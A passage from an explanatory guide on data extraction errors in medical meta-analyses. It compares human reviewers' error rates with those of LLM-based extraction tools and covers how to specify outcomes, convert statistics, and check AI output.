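|---|---|---|
| Numerical: the number is wrong | 49.2% | A review gave 482 patients with heart failure where the trial had 68. The 482 were patients who stopped treatment because of toxicity. |
| Ambiguous: the number has no traceable source | 29.9% | A review gave 9 and 17 cases of heart failure in the two arms. The trial report gave only a total of 14 cardiac events. |
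| Zero assumption: reviewers enter zero for an outcome the trial didn't report | 12.5% | A review gave no severe infections in either arm of a trial that reported nothing meeting its definition of severe infection. |
| Misidentification: the wrong trials are in the analysis | 6.5% | A review omitted a trial that reported diarrhoea. For severe rash, it counted two papers about one trial as two trials. |
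| Mismatching: the numbers are right but in the wrong arms | 1.9% | A review gave the arms 53 and 55 patients when they had 55 and 53. |

Errors of the same type can differ greatly in their effect on the results. Swapping group sizes of 53 and 55 patients hardly matters. But if a trial had equally large arms, with 15 deaths in the treatment arm and 20 in the control arm, swapping the deaths would change the risk ratio from 0.75 to 1.33. Xu and colleagues expect that assuming zero events when a trial doesn't report them will pull the pooled estimate towards no difference, which could make a harmful drug look safer.

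### How often errors change the result

To measure how the errors affected results, Xu and colleagues corrected the data and repeated the meta-analyses. They left out any with an ambiguous error, because nobody could tell what the right number was, which left 288 meta-analyses with at least one error of another type. The pooled effect changed by 20% or more in 37 of them (12.8%) and by 50% or more in 13 (4.5%). It changed direction in 10 (3.5%) and gained or lost statistical significance in 19 (6.6%). In one, an apparently clear harm disappeared when the odds ratio fell from 3.82 (confidence interval 1.27 to 11.45) to 0.93 (0.63 to 1.37).

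These percentages apply only to meta-analyses with errors. If those with ambiguous errors were affected equally often, about 4.4% of all the meta-analyses would change in significance.

Estimates of harms are especially sensitive to small errors because serious harms are usually rare. Xu and colleagues give the example of a trial with 50 patients in each arm, in which two patients died in the treatment arm and one in the control arm. The risk ratio is 2, but if a reviewer enters one death instead of two in the treatment arm, it drops to 1. In a trial with 15 deaths in the treatment arm and 20 in an equally large control arm, entering 14 instead of 15 only changes the risk ratio from 0.75 to 0.70. The small trial would be inconclusive either way, since the correct risk ratio has a confidence interval from about 0.2 to 21, but a review of a rare harm may consist almost entirely of trials like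 this.

The effect can be larger when reviewers also choose the wrong trials. Hamilton and colleagues describe a study by Ford of 16 meta-analyses of drugs for irritable bowel syndrome. The meta-analyses contained 80 extraction errors, missed 22 eligible trials and wrongly included 35. Correcting both kinds of error reversed the statistical significance of four of the 16 results, but that total doesn't separate the effect of extraction errors from that of trial selection.

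### When both answers are defensible

Two careful people can extract different numbers from the same report without either making a mistake. In *Disagreements in meta-analyses using outcomes measured on continuous or rating scales*, Tendal, Higgins and colleagues (2009) gave five experienced methodologists and five PhD students the reports of 45 trials from ten Cochrane reviews. The ten worked in separate rooms for a week, with the review protocols but not the finished reviews. Two people counted as agreeing on a trial if their standardised mean differences and confidence intervals were within 0.1 of each other.

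Pairs of people agreed 53% of the time on individual trials and 31% of the time on pooled results. All ten people agreed on only four trials. They disagreed most often because they made different choices, such as which groups to compare (15 trials) and which time point to use (nine). Errors were less common. Someone misread or mistyped a number in four trials, got the direction of the effect wrong in four and mistook a standard error for a standard deviation in two.

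One protocol asked for "long term" results, meaning after more than 26 weeks, and one of its trials had results at 6, 12 and 18 months. People could plausibly choose the longest follow-up, the time with the fewest dropouts or the time that best matched the other trial. Another trial report gave no standard deviations. The five students excluded that trial, and the five methodologists estimated five different standard deviations, which contributed to effects ranging from −1.82 to 0.34.

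In the study by Tendal and colleagues, ten people each extracted data for the same ten meta-analyses. Of the 100 pooled results, 14 led to a different conclusion from the published review. The study deliberately left out the step in which two people settle their differences, so a real team would have caught some of the errors, but two teams could still have made different choices.

Extracting simple counts also involves choices. Carroll, Scope and Kaltenthaler (2013), in *A case study of binary outcome data extraction across three systematic reviews*, compared three reviews of hip replacement after a fracture, including their own. Depending on the outcome, 8% to 17% of the numbers in the other two reviews were wrong. One trial, for example, reported seven deaths without specifying which arm they were in, and a review entered three for one arm and four for the other. Another 8% to 42% of the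 numbers differed because the reviewers made different choices. For instance, one review's count of repeat operations left out three that surgeons had planned but not yet done.

Carroll and colleagues describe the effect on the pooled results as small. For repeat operations, though, the risk ratio was 0.33 (0.17 to 0.64) with their own review's data and 0.47 (0.22 to 1.01) with another review's. Only the first interval excludes 1, so the two reviews could have reported the result differently.

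Hamilton and colleagues repeated ten published reviews and traced the causes of disagreement. They found 27 discrepancies across the 40 trial reports from which both they and the original reviewers had extracted data. Nine were trivial differences between software packages, seven came from reading values off graphs, and seven arose because the original reviewers hadn't explained how they chose among several results. Only three were errors by the original reviewers, such as counting patients twice. The remaining one had no clear cause.

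Hamilton and colleagues attributed 3 of 27 discrepancies (11%) to reviewer error, and Xu and colleagues counted errors in 17% of all trial entries. Hamilton and colleagues call the two figures consistent, but they aren't comparable because their denominators differ. The 17% also includes entries that may be correct. If every ambiguous entry and every assumed zero were correct, the error rate would fall from 17.0% to 9.8%.

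### Comparing AI with people

Human accuracy is therefore a poor fixed target for AI. The students' error rate is 35% if each number counts separately and 62% if one wrong number makes the whole trial wrong. Omissions can also make up most of the errors or not count at all, depending on the scoring. A 10% error rate for an AI tool doesn't show whether it is better or worse than people unless both extracted the same items from the same trials and were scored by the same rules.

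Testing AI against a published review can also count correct extractions as errors. If all the entries that Xu and colleagues couldn't reproduce were wrong, an AI that extracted every entry in their sample correctly would match the reviews only 83% of the time. It would also be marked wrong for choosing the 12-month result where the reviewers had chosen 18 months, even if the protocol allowed both.

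Researchers can reduce the problem by checking the trial report whenever the AI and the published review disagree, and deciding whether one or both answers are acceptable. But this will miss cases where the AI and the review have the same wrong number.

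## Specifying exactly which number is wanted

A reviewer or an AI tool can copy a number correctly and still enter the wrong result. SELECT2, a trial of removing blood clots from the brain arteries of people with large strokes, reported both deaths in hospital and deaths within 90 days. *MetaRigor* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a general-purpose AI agent that extracted data from SELECT2 for a review that needed the 90-day deaths. The agent entered the hospital deaths instead, which were 42 of 178 patients in the treatment arm and 44 of 174 in the control arm. The correct numbers were 68 of 177 and 71 of 171.

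Both pairs give a risk ratio of 0.93, so nothing would look odd in a forest plot. But the hospital figures contain 86 deaths instead of 139, which would roughly halve the trial's weight in a meta-analysis. Searching the trial report for the numbers wouldn't expose the mistake either, because the report does contain them.

### What identifies a result

Li and colleagues advise reviewers to collect five things about every outcome: what it is, which instrument measured it, whether each patient's value is a final measurement or a change, how the trial summarised the values (as a mean, for example), and when it was measured. Each result also has a unit and belongs to a particular study, comparison, arm and group of analysed patients.

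Take an invented trial that randomised 100 people with high blood pressure, 50 to a drug and 50 to placebo. After 12 months, the mean systolic pressure was 136 mmHg (millimetres of mercury) in the drug arm and 138 in the placebo arm. The mean difference was −2, with a 95% confidence interval from −5.92 to 1.92. The standard deviation was 10 in each arm, but the results table gives only the standard error of each mean, 1.41. The full identity of the number 136 has eight parts:

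| Part | Wanted | Easily confused with |
|---|---|---|
| Study | This trial, by its registration number | Another trial of the same drug |
| Comparison | Drug against placebo | In a larger trial, a second dose against placebo |
| Arm | Drug | Placebo |
| Outcome definition | Systolic pressure, measured with a cuff in the clinic | Diastolic pressure, or a 24-hour monitor |
| Time point | 12 months | 6 months |
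| Analysed population | Everyone randomised | Only patients who took their tablets as directed |
| Unit | mmHg | Percentage fall |
| Final value or change | Final value | Change from baseline |

The registration number matters because one trial can lead to a journal article, several conference abstracts, a registry record and a later follow-up paper, which don't always cite each other or share authors. A reviewer who doesn't realise they describe the same trial may count the same patients twice. When there is no registration number, Li and colleagues suggest matching reports by sponsor, location, dates and number of patients.

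Counts also have units, such as patients or events. If nine patients in an arm had 14 falls between them, the count used for the risk ratio is nine. Higgins and colleagues give the example of fertility trials, in which a woman may go through several treatment cycles. A reviewer who enters the number of cycles as the total, instead of the number of women, counts each cycle as a separate patient.

### Twelve answers to one question

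Suppose the invented trial measured clinic systolic pressure at 3, 6 and 12 months. It reported final values and changes from baseline, first for everyone and then for only those who took their tablets as directed. "The blood pressure result" could be any of these 12 mean differences, all in mmHg:

| | Everyone, final | Everyone, change | Took tablets, final | Took tablets, change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
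| 3 months | −4 | −5 | −5 | −6 |
| 6 months | −5 | −6 | −6 | −7 |
| 12 months | −2 | −3 | −4 | −5 |

The changes look better than the final values because the drug arm happened to start 1 mmHg higher. Adding results from a 24-hour monitor would double the number of answers to 24, and adding diastolic pressure would double it again to 48.

*An empirical investigation of the potential impact of selective inclusion of results*, the protocol for a study of how reviewers choose among results, lists other reasons a trial may have several results to choose from. The trial may have several intervention or control groups, or give effect estimates with and without statistical adjustment. A crossover trial, where each patient gets both treatments in turn, may also report separate results for each period.

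All 12 numbers are correct, but a reviewer who expects the drug to work could choose −7 and justify the choice afterwards. An AI tool with no further instructions might take the result in the abstract, which could well be the most favourable one.

### Choosing before extraction starts

To prevent this, the team can write a rule into the protocol before anyone sees the results. For a review that includes the invented trial, it could read:

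1. Use systolic pressure from a clinic cuff. If the trial report doesn't give it, use the 24-hour monitor.
2. Use the time point closest to 12 months, within the range of 9 to 15 months. If two are equally close, use the later one.
3. Use everyone randomised, in the arm they were assigned to. If the trial report doesn't give this, use the largest analysed group and record which it was.
4. Use final values. If the trial report gives only changes, extract those and label them as changes.
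5. If the abstract and the results table disagree, use the table and ask the trial's authors.

This rule gives −2. Step 3 follows most Cochrane reviews, which estimate the effect of assigning patients to a treatment, whether or not they keep taking it. Patients who stop may differ from those who continue, so leaving them out can bias the comparison.

The order of the steps can change which result is extracted. If a trial reported 6-month results for everyone but 12-month results only for those who took their tablets, this rule would give the 12-month result, because the time point comes first. A team that cares more about including everyone would need to put step 3 before step 2 and widen the range of acceptable time points.

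Step 2 includes a tie-break because people in the study by Tendal and colleagues chose different time points when the protocol left the choice open. Using the longest follow-up from every trial would be simpler, but Higgins and colleagues warn that it can make the trials less consistent, since one may have followed patients for six months and another for five years.

Li and colleagues mention two alternatives to a ranked list: taking the result with the median effect, or averaging all the eligible results. Both leave the team little room to choose the result it prefers. But the team has to extract every eligible result first, and the median result might be measured at 3 months in one trial and 12 months in another. A ranked list is easier to apply and check. The team will probably still find a trial that the rule doesn't cover, and if it then changes the rule, the review should report the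 change.

### Turning the form into instructions for AI

Extraction forms often rely on knowledge that the reviewers share but have never written down. In *Using Elicit AI research assistant for data extraction in systematic reviews*, Lagisz, Mizuno and colleagues tested Elicit, an AI research tool, on seven published reviews in the environmental and life sciences. The reviews' descriptions of their data items were often too vague to use as instructions. For example, Elicit often took a mention of ethics approval as evidence that a study had a registered protocol. A definition that asks for a registration number or a link to the protocol would help prevent this error.

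Lagisz and colleagues tried up to five wordings of each instruction, aiming for correct answers on at least seven of eight articles. They reached this target for 70 of 90 items, 30 of them with the first wording. On eight new articles per review, only 48 of those 70 items met it. Some of the wording may have fitted the first articles too closely, though with so few articles, chance would also account for some of the drop.

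In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review protocol*, Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2025) skipped most of this refinement and gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the protocol of a planning policy review as its instructions. In two versions of the test, accuracy was 83% and 100% for citation details such as author and year, but 10% and 16% for loosely defined items such as a policy's strengths and weaknesses. Vague wording probably explains only part of this gap, because a policy's strengths would be harder to identify than its publication year even if the form defined them well. Newer models might also do better.

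A workable instruction for a data item has five elements:

- one definition that covers every part of the result's identity;
- a list of allowed values, with an "other" option if the list may be incomplete;
- separate codes for "not reported", "not applicable" and "cannot tell";
- a required quotation from the trial report;
- separate fields for the values in the trial report and the values the team calculates from them.

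Without the code for "not reported", missing counts may be recorded as zero, as they were in some of the reviews that Xu and colleagues checked. Zero is right only if the trial report states that nobody had the event. Li and colleagues point out that some trials report only harms that affected at least 5% of participants. In an arm of 50, that would leave out any harm that affected one or two patients. "Cannot tell" is for unclear information, and it shows the team what to ask the trial's authors about.

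*AUTOFOREST* (Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, 2026) includes the instruction that its extraction system gives to an LLM. The instruction sensibly tells the LLM to use the time point closest to the one of interest, or else the latest. But the answer template accepts only numbers and has no code for a missing value, which may encourage the LLM to supply a number that isn't in the trial report. The LLM is asked to explain its reasoning but doesn't have to provide a quotation, and the instruction doesn't specify the analysed population. People also make mistakes without clear directions. In the same study, a clinician working by hand took data from the wrong results section and got only three of eight numbers right.

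A quotation needs to include enough context to identify the result. The row label "in-hospital mortality" would have exposed the mistake with SELECT2, but "42/178" alone would not. For a number in a table, the AI should copy the table's title, the row and column headings and any relevant footnote. Xie and colleagues also have their system mark each candidate result as a match, a mismatch or unresolved, and don't allow it to use numbers from memory.

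### A vague instruction and a precise one

Here is a vague instruction for the invented trial:

> Extract the blood pressure result and its standard deviation for each arm.

The results table gives "136 ± 1.41" for the drug arm, and a footnote identifies the second number as a standard error. The instruction is to extract a standard deviation, and 1.41 is the only measure of spread in the table, so the AI may well return 1.41 instead of the true standard deviation, 10. The mistake would make the trial look as precise as one with about 2,500 patients per arm. The AI could also return the 6-month result, since the instruction doesn't exclude it.

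A precise instruction is much longer:

> Extract systolic blood pressure in mmHg, measured with a cuff in the clinic, for the drug arm and the placebo arm. Use the time point between 9 and 15 months that is closest to 12 months, or the later one if two are equally close. Use final values, not changes from baseline. Include everyone randomised, in the arm they were assigned to. For each arm, enter the mean, the number of patients measured and the measure of spread exactly as printed. Label the spread with one of these: SD, SE, 95% CI, interquartile range or "cannot tell". Do not calculate or convert anything. If the report does not give a value, enter "not reported", never 0. If several results fit, list them all and enter "unresolved". For every value, copy the sentence it came from or, if it came from a table, the table's title, row and column headings and footnotes.

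The correct entries for the drug arm are now 136, 50, 1.41 and "SE". The AI can still misread the footnote, but a person checking the entry would see the footnote too. This version leaves out the fallbacks in the protocol's rule, such as the 24-hour monitor, so the AI enters "not reported" for trials without the preferred result, and a person decides what to use.

Reviewers can pilot the instruction as they would any other extraction form, with the AI as one of the two extractors. Lagisz and colleagues suggest using Elicit this way to test how clear an extraction protocol is.

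### Converting what the trial report gives

Li and colleagues strongly recommend recording results in the format of the trial report and converting them in a later step. A checker can find 1.41 in the invented trial's table but would look in vain for 10. If the conversion is wrong, the team can also correct the formula without extracting the data again. A spreadsheet can do the arithmetic, using these formulas, where n is the number of patients in an arm:

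| From | To | Formula | Invented trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error of one arm's mean | Standard deviation | SE × √n | 1.41 × √50 = 9.97 |
| 95% confidence interval of a mean difference | Standard error of the difference | (upper limit − lower limit) / 3.92 | (1.92 + 5.92) / 3.92 = 2 |
| Standard error of a mean difference | Standard deviation | SE / √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) | 2 / √(1/50 + 1/50) = 10 |
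| Percentage | Count | percentage × n / 100 | 24% of 50 = 12 |
| Interquartile range | Approximate standard deviation | (upper quartile − lower quartile) / 1.35 | (143 − 129) / 1.35 = 10.4 |

The first answer is 9.97 instead of 10 because the trial report rounded the standard error. The first and third formulas are easy to mix up. Multiplying the standard error of the difference by √50 would give 14.1, which is wrong because that standard error reflects the uncertainty of both arms.

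The divisor 3.92 is twice 1.96, the multiplier for a 95% interval in a large trial. With fewer than about 60 patients per arm, trial authors should use a slightly larger multiplier from the t distribution. The invented trial's interval uses 1.96. If a reviewer assumed the t distribution instead, the divisor would be 3.97 and the standard error about 1.98. The difference is trivial here but larger in very small trials.

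For a risk ratio or another ratio, the reviewer takes logarithms of the confidence limits before calculating the standard error. A 95% confidence interval from 0.41 to 1.38 gives a standard error of (ln 1.38 − ln 0.41) / 3.92 = 0.31 for the log risk ratio.

An exact P value from a t-test can also yield a standard error. In the invented trial, P = 0.32 corresponds to a t statistic of 1.00, and dividing the size of the difference by t gives a standard error of 2 / 1.00 = 2. This calculation can't be done from "not significant", which could mean any P value above 0.05.

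Some trial reports don't label the measure of spread, and Higgins and colleagues note that authors sometimes confuse standard errors with standard deviations. The confidence interval can show which one was reported. If 1.41 were the standard deviation in the invented trial, the standard error of the difference would be 0.28 and the interval would run from −2.55 to −1.45. The printed interval is about seven times as wide, so 1.41 must be the standard error.

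The difficulty with percentages is knowing the denominator. Suppose 24% of the drug arm reached their target blood pressure, but it is unclear whether that is out of all 50 patients or only the 48 who came to the last visit. The denominator must be 50, because 12 of 50 is 24%, whereas 11 of 48 rounds to 23% and 12 of 48 is 25%. This check is less helpful in larger arms, where several counts can round to the same percentage. In an arm of 400, a rounded 12% could mean 46 to 49 patients.

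Medians need more caution, since trial authors often report them because the data are skewed. If values are spread evenly around the middle, the median is close to the mean, and in a large sample with a roughly normal distribution, the interquartile range is about 1.35 standard deviations wide. But if the median hospital stay is 4 days and the quartiles are 2 and 11, a few long stays have probably pulled the mean well above 4, and the team shouldn't use this conversion. Higgins and colleagues also advise against estimating a standard deviation from the lowest and highest values, because the range depends on a few extreme patients and grows with sample size.

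A change from baseline has its own standard deviation, which reviewers can't work out from the baseline and final standard deviations alone. It also depends on the correlation between patients' baseline and final measurements, which trials rarely report. If the baseline and final standard deviations are both 10, the standard deviation of the change is 10 with a correlation of 0.5 but only 6.3 with a correlation of 0.8. Reviewers can ask the trial's investigators for the missing standard deviation, compare the final values instead, or use a standard deviation from a similar trial. If they use one from another trial, they should record it as an estimate and test whether the pooled result depends on it.

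## How extraction systems turn a trial report into a table

Even with precise instructions, an LLM can't reliably extract a number if the text it receives is incomplete. The number may be in a supplement that nobody downloaded, or in a table that lost its column headings when software converted the PDF to text. An extraction system therefore includes several steps besides the LLM, and each can introduce or catch errors.

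### Tools before LLMs

Kiritchenko, de Bruijn and colleagues (2010) trained a tool called ExaCT on 132 trial reports in which an expert had marked or corrected the relevant passages. A separate classifier for each item, such as the date enrolment began, scores every sentence in a new report and keeps the five best. A simple hand-written rule then picks out the answer, for example the first date in the sentence. On 50 new reports of drug trials, 66% of ExaCT's answers were fully correct and another 28% were partly correct.

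ExaCT extracts 21 items, including the names of the outcomes and when the trial measured them, but none of the results. If a trial compares several drugs, ExaCT can't match each dose to its drug. In the test, it also missed eight sentences about funding because they came after the reference list, which it didn't search. None of the training reports had funding sentences there.

Gates, Gates and colleagues (2021) tested ExaCT independently in *Creating efficiencies in the extraction of data from randomized trials*. They used 75 trials involving children and young people, and only a quarter of the trials tested drugs. A median of 48% of ExaCT's answers were fully correct. Reviewers needed 17.9 hours to check and correct its output for all 75 trials, and 21.6 hours to extract the same items by hand.

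RobotReviewer's developers got their training examples with less work. According to *Automation of systematic reviews of biomedical literature*, they used Cochrane's database of reviews, which already contained people's judgements about bias. *Machine learning to help researchers evaluate biases in clinical trials* explains that RobotReviewer shows the sentences behind each of its judgements, and that a reviewer can accept or change the judgement.

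Few of the older methods could do what a meta-analysis needs. In *Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation*, Schmidt, Finnerty Mutlu and colleagues (2025) found 117 publications on automated extraction up to 2024. Only 30 used full texts, and only nine led to a publicly available tool. In *Automatically Extracting Numerical Results from Randomized Controlled Trials with Large Language Models*, Yun (2024) writes that earlier language software could not extract numerical results accurately. Yun tested seven LLMs on this task without labelled examples. They did poorly on complex outcomes and on totals they had to calculate because the report didn't state them. But a single LLM could now attempt any item a reviewer could describe, and 17 of the 117 publications used LLMs.

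### Getting the document into the system

An extraction system needs the article, its supplements and the trial's registry record. *meta-pipe* (Lin and Yeh, 2026) describes a system that searches for articles in Unpaywall, a database of free copies, and leaves people to find the rest. That system can't extract data reliably from supplements, which is a serious gap because many trials report harms there. Registry records are often easier to process because ClinicalTrials.gov publishes results in a standard format that a program can download. An extraction system should record which document each number came from. If the article gives 12 deaths and the registry gives 13, a person should decide which to use.

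Most articles are PDFs, which store the position of each character on the page but often don't record which cells form a row or column. Conversion software has to work that out from the spacing. Suppose the invented blood pressure trial printed its results like this, with "Drug" and "Placebo" each centred over two columns:

| | Drug, 6 months | Drug, 12 months | Placebo, 6 months | Placebo, 12 months |
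|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean systolic pressure | 133 | 136 | 138 | 138 |

A poor converter might turn the numbers into "133 136 138 138" and put all the headings on a separate line. An LLM could then mistake the first two numbers for the drug and placebo results at 6 months, and the last two for the results at 12 months. The 12-month difference between drug and placebo would be 0 instead of −2.

Good converters do much better than this. The one in AUTOFOREST, the system that Pronesti and colleagues built, found 98.1% of the 206 tables in their 56 trial reports and got 97.8% of the numerical cells right. At that rate, a table with 50 numbers would still contain about one error. Other systems ignore tables. *OpenExtract* (2026) describes an open-source tool that processes only the running text, so it misses anything that appears only in a table or figure.

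*Performance of two large language models for data extraction in evidence synthesis* (2024) shows how much document conversion once mattered. The researchers gave Claude 2 and GPT-4 the PDFs of ten articles. Claude 2 extracted 96.3% of the items correctly and GPT-4 only 68.8%, but most of GPT-4's errors came from the third-party plug-in it needed to open the PDFs. When the researchers supplied selected text from the PDFs instead, Claude 2 reached 98.7% and GPT-4 reached 100%. The selected text also made the task easier, because the models no longer had to search the whole article.

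Many newer models accept images of the pages, which preserve the layout, so the LLM can use a heading's position to tell which columns it covers. It can also use figures, which text conversion usually drops. The LLM can still misread a table, for example by taking a number from the row above. If a graph has no printed values, the LLM can only estimate them. People also disagree about such estimates, which caused seven of the 27 discrepancies that Hamilton and colleagues traced. As a precaution, a system could extract each number from both the image and the converted text, and flag any that differ.

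### The whole report or selected passages

An LLM can process only a limited amount of text at once. This limit is its context window, and developers measure it in tokens, which are words or parts of words. To stay within it, many systems use retrieval-augmented generation:

1. A program splits the report into chunks of text.
2. It converts each chunk into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
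3. It converts the reviewer's question in the same way and finds the chunks whose numbers are most similar.
4. The LLM receives only those chunks and answers from them.

The search can miss the right passage or return one that resembles it. In *Assessing the Feasibility and Acceptability of a Bespoke Large Language Model Pipeline*, Simmons, Evans and colleagues (2025) tested such a system at the UK Health Security Agency, using the LLM Llama 3-70B. When they asked for the study period, the system sometimes returned the dates when the journal received or accepted the manuscript. For outcomes, it sometimes used passages from the introduction or discussion about research in general. Of its 173 answers, 42% were fully accurate, though reviewers rated 68% as acceptable. Retrieval errors probably explain only some of the inaccurate answers, because the questions were also brief ("What was the study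 design?") and Llama 3 is now an old model.

Extraction systems no longer need retrieval for most trial reports, because a typical report has 10,000 to 20,000 tokens and many current models accept hundreds of thousands. Lin and Yeh's system, for example, passes the full text to the LLM. Retrieval is still useful for the clinical study reports that drug companies write for regulators, which can be thousands of pages long.

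Adding more stages doesn't necessarily help. *Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?* (2026) compares three methods on 90 papers about intercropping (growing different crops together). Asking the LLM directly gave the highest score with all six models. Part of this lead came from differences in how often each method returned a usable table. On papers where all three methods returned one, asking directly still scored highest with four of the six models.

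### How much the instruction matters

Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2026) compared ways of instructing LLMs in *What level of automation is “good enough”?* Their test covers 58 trials from six meta-analyses on high blood pressure, diabetes and orthopaedics. In April 2025, the researchers gave the trial reports to three LLMs and compared four strategies:

- a detailed but general instruction to extract the study's characteristics and results;
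- the same instruction, after which the LLM reviewed and revised its own answers;
- a merger of the three LLMs' answers to the general instruction;
- an instruction tailored to each meta-analysis, which named the outcomes it needed.

They measured sensitivity (also called recall), which is the share of the required data items that the LLM extracted correctly. For statistical results, which included sample sizes, means and standard deviations, sensitivity was:

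| Strategy | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General instruction | 21% | 45% | 39% |
| General instruction and self-review | 23% | 44% | 46% |
| Tailored instruction | 38% | 76% | 70% |

Merging the three models' answers gave 43%. When the LLMs did supply a statistical result, it was correct 81% to 95% of the time, depending on the model and strategy. Omissions made up 88% of the errors across all types of data.

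Tailored instructions raised sensitivity by an average of 14.8 percentage points across the three models and all types of data, though the paper's abstract describes this average as "up to 15%". For statistical results alone, the average gain was about 26 points. Self-review added less than two points on average across all types of data, perhaps because an LLM that misses a result once is likely to miss it again.

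Part of the gain from tailoring comes from how the test was scored. The reference standard contained only the outcomes used in the published meta-analyses, and the general instruction didn't name them, so an LLM could extract a different outcome correctly and get no credit. The test is good evidence that reviewers should name the outcomes they want, but it probably understates how well these models could find a number.

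The test's results also call for some caution because Gemini scored all the answers, including its own. *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* warns that letting LLMs assess their own output raises concerns about bias. However, Gemini didn't know which model had produced each answer, and people who checked 900 of its scores agreed with 96% of them. The article lengths that Li, Mathrani and Susnjak report, 775 to 3,871 tokens, are also implausibly short for full trial reports. Every length in their table is one more than a multiple of 258, the fixed number of tokens that Gemini 2.0 counted for each PDF page, so the lengths probably reflect the number of pages and don't show how much text the other two models received.

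### From an answer to a row in the table

A paragraph of prose is hard to load into a spreadsheet, so extraction systems ask the LLM for structured output, a record with fixed fields and allowed values. The usual format is JSON, which other programs can read. For the drug arm of the invented trial, the record might contain:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Systolic pressure, clinic cuff, mmHg |
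| Time point | 12 months |
| Arm | Drug |
| Mean | 136 |
| Patients measured | 50 |
| Spread, as printed | 1.41 |
| Type of spread | SE |
| Source | Article, page 6, results table, row "Mean systolic pressure", column "Drug, 12 months", footnote a |

Some LLM services can force the output to fit the required fields. This prevents missing fields and stray text, but the entries can still be wrong. For example, the 6-month mean, 133, would fit the "Mean" field just as well as 136.

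The "Source" field is part of the value's provenance, the record of where it was found and how it was derived. If the LLM supplies a quotation, a program can check that the same words occur in the document, which exposes invented quotations. The program can't determine whether the quotation supports the right answer, so a person needs to see it in context. ExaCT already showed this context well in 2010, with a final interface that displays the report beside the answers and highlights each suggested sentence in place. A checker took 7 minutes 21 seconds per report with this interface and 9 minutes 31 seconds with an earlier one, though the reports were different.

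AUTOFOREST displays the LLM's explanation for each number but doesn't highlight the evidence in the document, which Pronesti and colleagues list as a limitation. An explanation is a poor substitute for a source link because the LLM also generates the explanation and can convincingly describe the wrong table.

Ordinary code should do the arithmetic, such as converting a standard error to a standard deviation or adding up totals. If a report lists four deaths from heart disease, six from cancer and two from other causes, the LLM can copy the three counts and a program can add them to get 12. A person should first confirm that the categories don't overlap, because adding up three types of infection could count the same patient three times.

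Both AUTOFOREST and the system by Lin and Yeh run the meta-analysis in R, a statistical programming language. Lin and Yeh's system also copies the pooled estimates from R's output files into the draft review, so the LLM cannot change them.

### Automatic checks

Once the values are in a table, a program can test whether they are possible and whether they fit together. Useful checks include:

- no arm has more patients with an event than patients;
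- the arms add up to the number of people randomised;
- each count matches the percentage in the report;
- the confidence interval matches the means and standard errors.

The last check would catch a standard error that the LLM had recorded as a standard deviation, because the calculated interval would be far narrower than the printed one.

These checks are easy to run, but they can't detect a number that is correct but answers the wrong question. The figure for hospital deaths from SELECT2 would pass all of them. Lin and Yeh list similar failures in their own system, which can take data from the wrong table or confuse the results for everyone randomised with those for patients who followed the treatment plan. They haven't yet published any test of the system's accuracy, so it is unclear how often these failures happen.

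### Using more than one model

Another way to find errors is to have two LLMs extract the same data and compare their answers, as human reviewers do in dual extraction. In 2024, a team tried this for a living review, which reviewers update as new trials appear. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus extracted 23 items from publications about prostate cancer trials. The team refined the instructions on five publications and tested them on another 17. Both models received the text in chunks, along with images of the pages with tables or figures.

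GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus agreed on 342 of the 391 test answers (87%), and 94% of these shared answers were correct. On the other 49, GPT-4 Turbo was right 41% of the time and Claude 3 Opus 50%. The team then gave each model the other's answer and told it to check that answer against the source. After this exchange, the models agreed on 25 of the 49, and 76% of those answers were correct. The extraction cost $3.40 per publication, and the exchange cost another $2.06.

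Disagreement was therefore a good sign that a person should look at the report, but the models also agreed on some wrong answers. About 21 of their 342 shared answers (6%) were wrong. Each model alone got roughly 10% of the answers wrong, so if their errors had been unrelated, both would have been wrong on only about four. The exchange reduced the disagreements left for people to settle from 49 to 24, but about six of the 25 new agreements were also wrong.

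Nearly all the shared errors were omissions. When both models supplied the same value, it was almost always correct, but sometimes both missed a value that was in the report. A team using this design should therefore have a person check the items that both models mark as "not reported".

In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini Pro*, Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026) tested a similar pair of newer models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models had to extract 48 items from each of eight studies of repeat knee ligament surgery in children.

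With three models, a system can take a majority vote. If each model is right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, at least two will be right 97% of the time. The benefit shrinks when the models share errors or differ greatly in quality. Li, Mathrani and Susnjak tested a merger that kept any value two of the three models agreed on. Its average sensitivity was 14 points higher than that of GPT-4o-mini, the weakest model, when each model used the general instruction alone. It was 4 points higher than Gemini's and almost the same as Grok's. For statistical results, Gemini alone did slightly better than the merger.

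Comparing two runs of the same model can also expose random errors. In *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model* (Gartlehner, 2024), Claude 2 extracted 160 items from ten trial reports and repeated the task four weeks later. It got 3.7% of the items wrong the first time and 3.1% the second. With one exception, the errors were on different items, so comparing the two runs would have exposed nearly all of them.

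Repeating an extraction won't expose an error caused by the input or the instruction. If the converter has scrambled a table or the instruction doesn't specify the time point, one model or several may give the same wrong answer every time. Agreement is more informative when the extractions use different methods, for example when one model works from page images and another from converted text.

### Why stated confidence can mislead

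Some systems ask the LLM to rate its confidence in each answer. This would save a lot of checking if the ratings were calibrated, meaning about 90% of answers rated at 90% confidence were correct. Lin and Yeh say the confidence scores in their system are uncalibrated, and they use them only to help decide what people should check.

An LLM generates a confidence rating the same way it generates the rest of its answer. The rating isn't a measured error rate, and the LLM usually gets no feedback on how often its earlier "high confidence" answers in the review were wrong. It may also rate how accurately it copied a number rather than whether that was the number the review needed. For example, the hospital deaths in SELECT2 are clearly printed, so an LLM could give them a high confidence rating even though the review needed the 90-day deaths.

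Confidence ratings from different models aren't necessarily comparable either. Li, Mathrani and Susnjak tested a method that merged the answers of three models. When all three disagreed, it chose the answer with the highest stated confidence, which favours whichever model tends to give the highest ratings.

A team can find out how often values at each confidence level are wrong in its own review by checking a random sample from each. If 12 of 100 "high confidence" values are wrong, the team shouldn't exempt that group from checking. If "low confidence" values are wrong much more often, the ratings are still useful for deciding what to check first.

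## Judging how accurate AI extraction is and where it goes wrong

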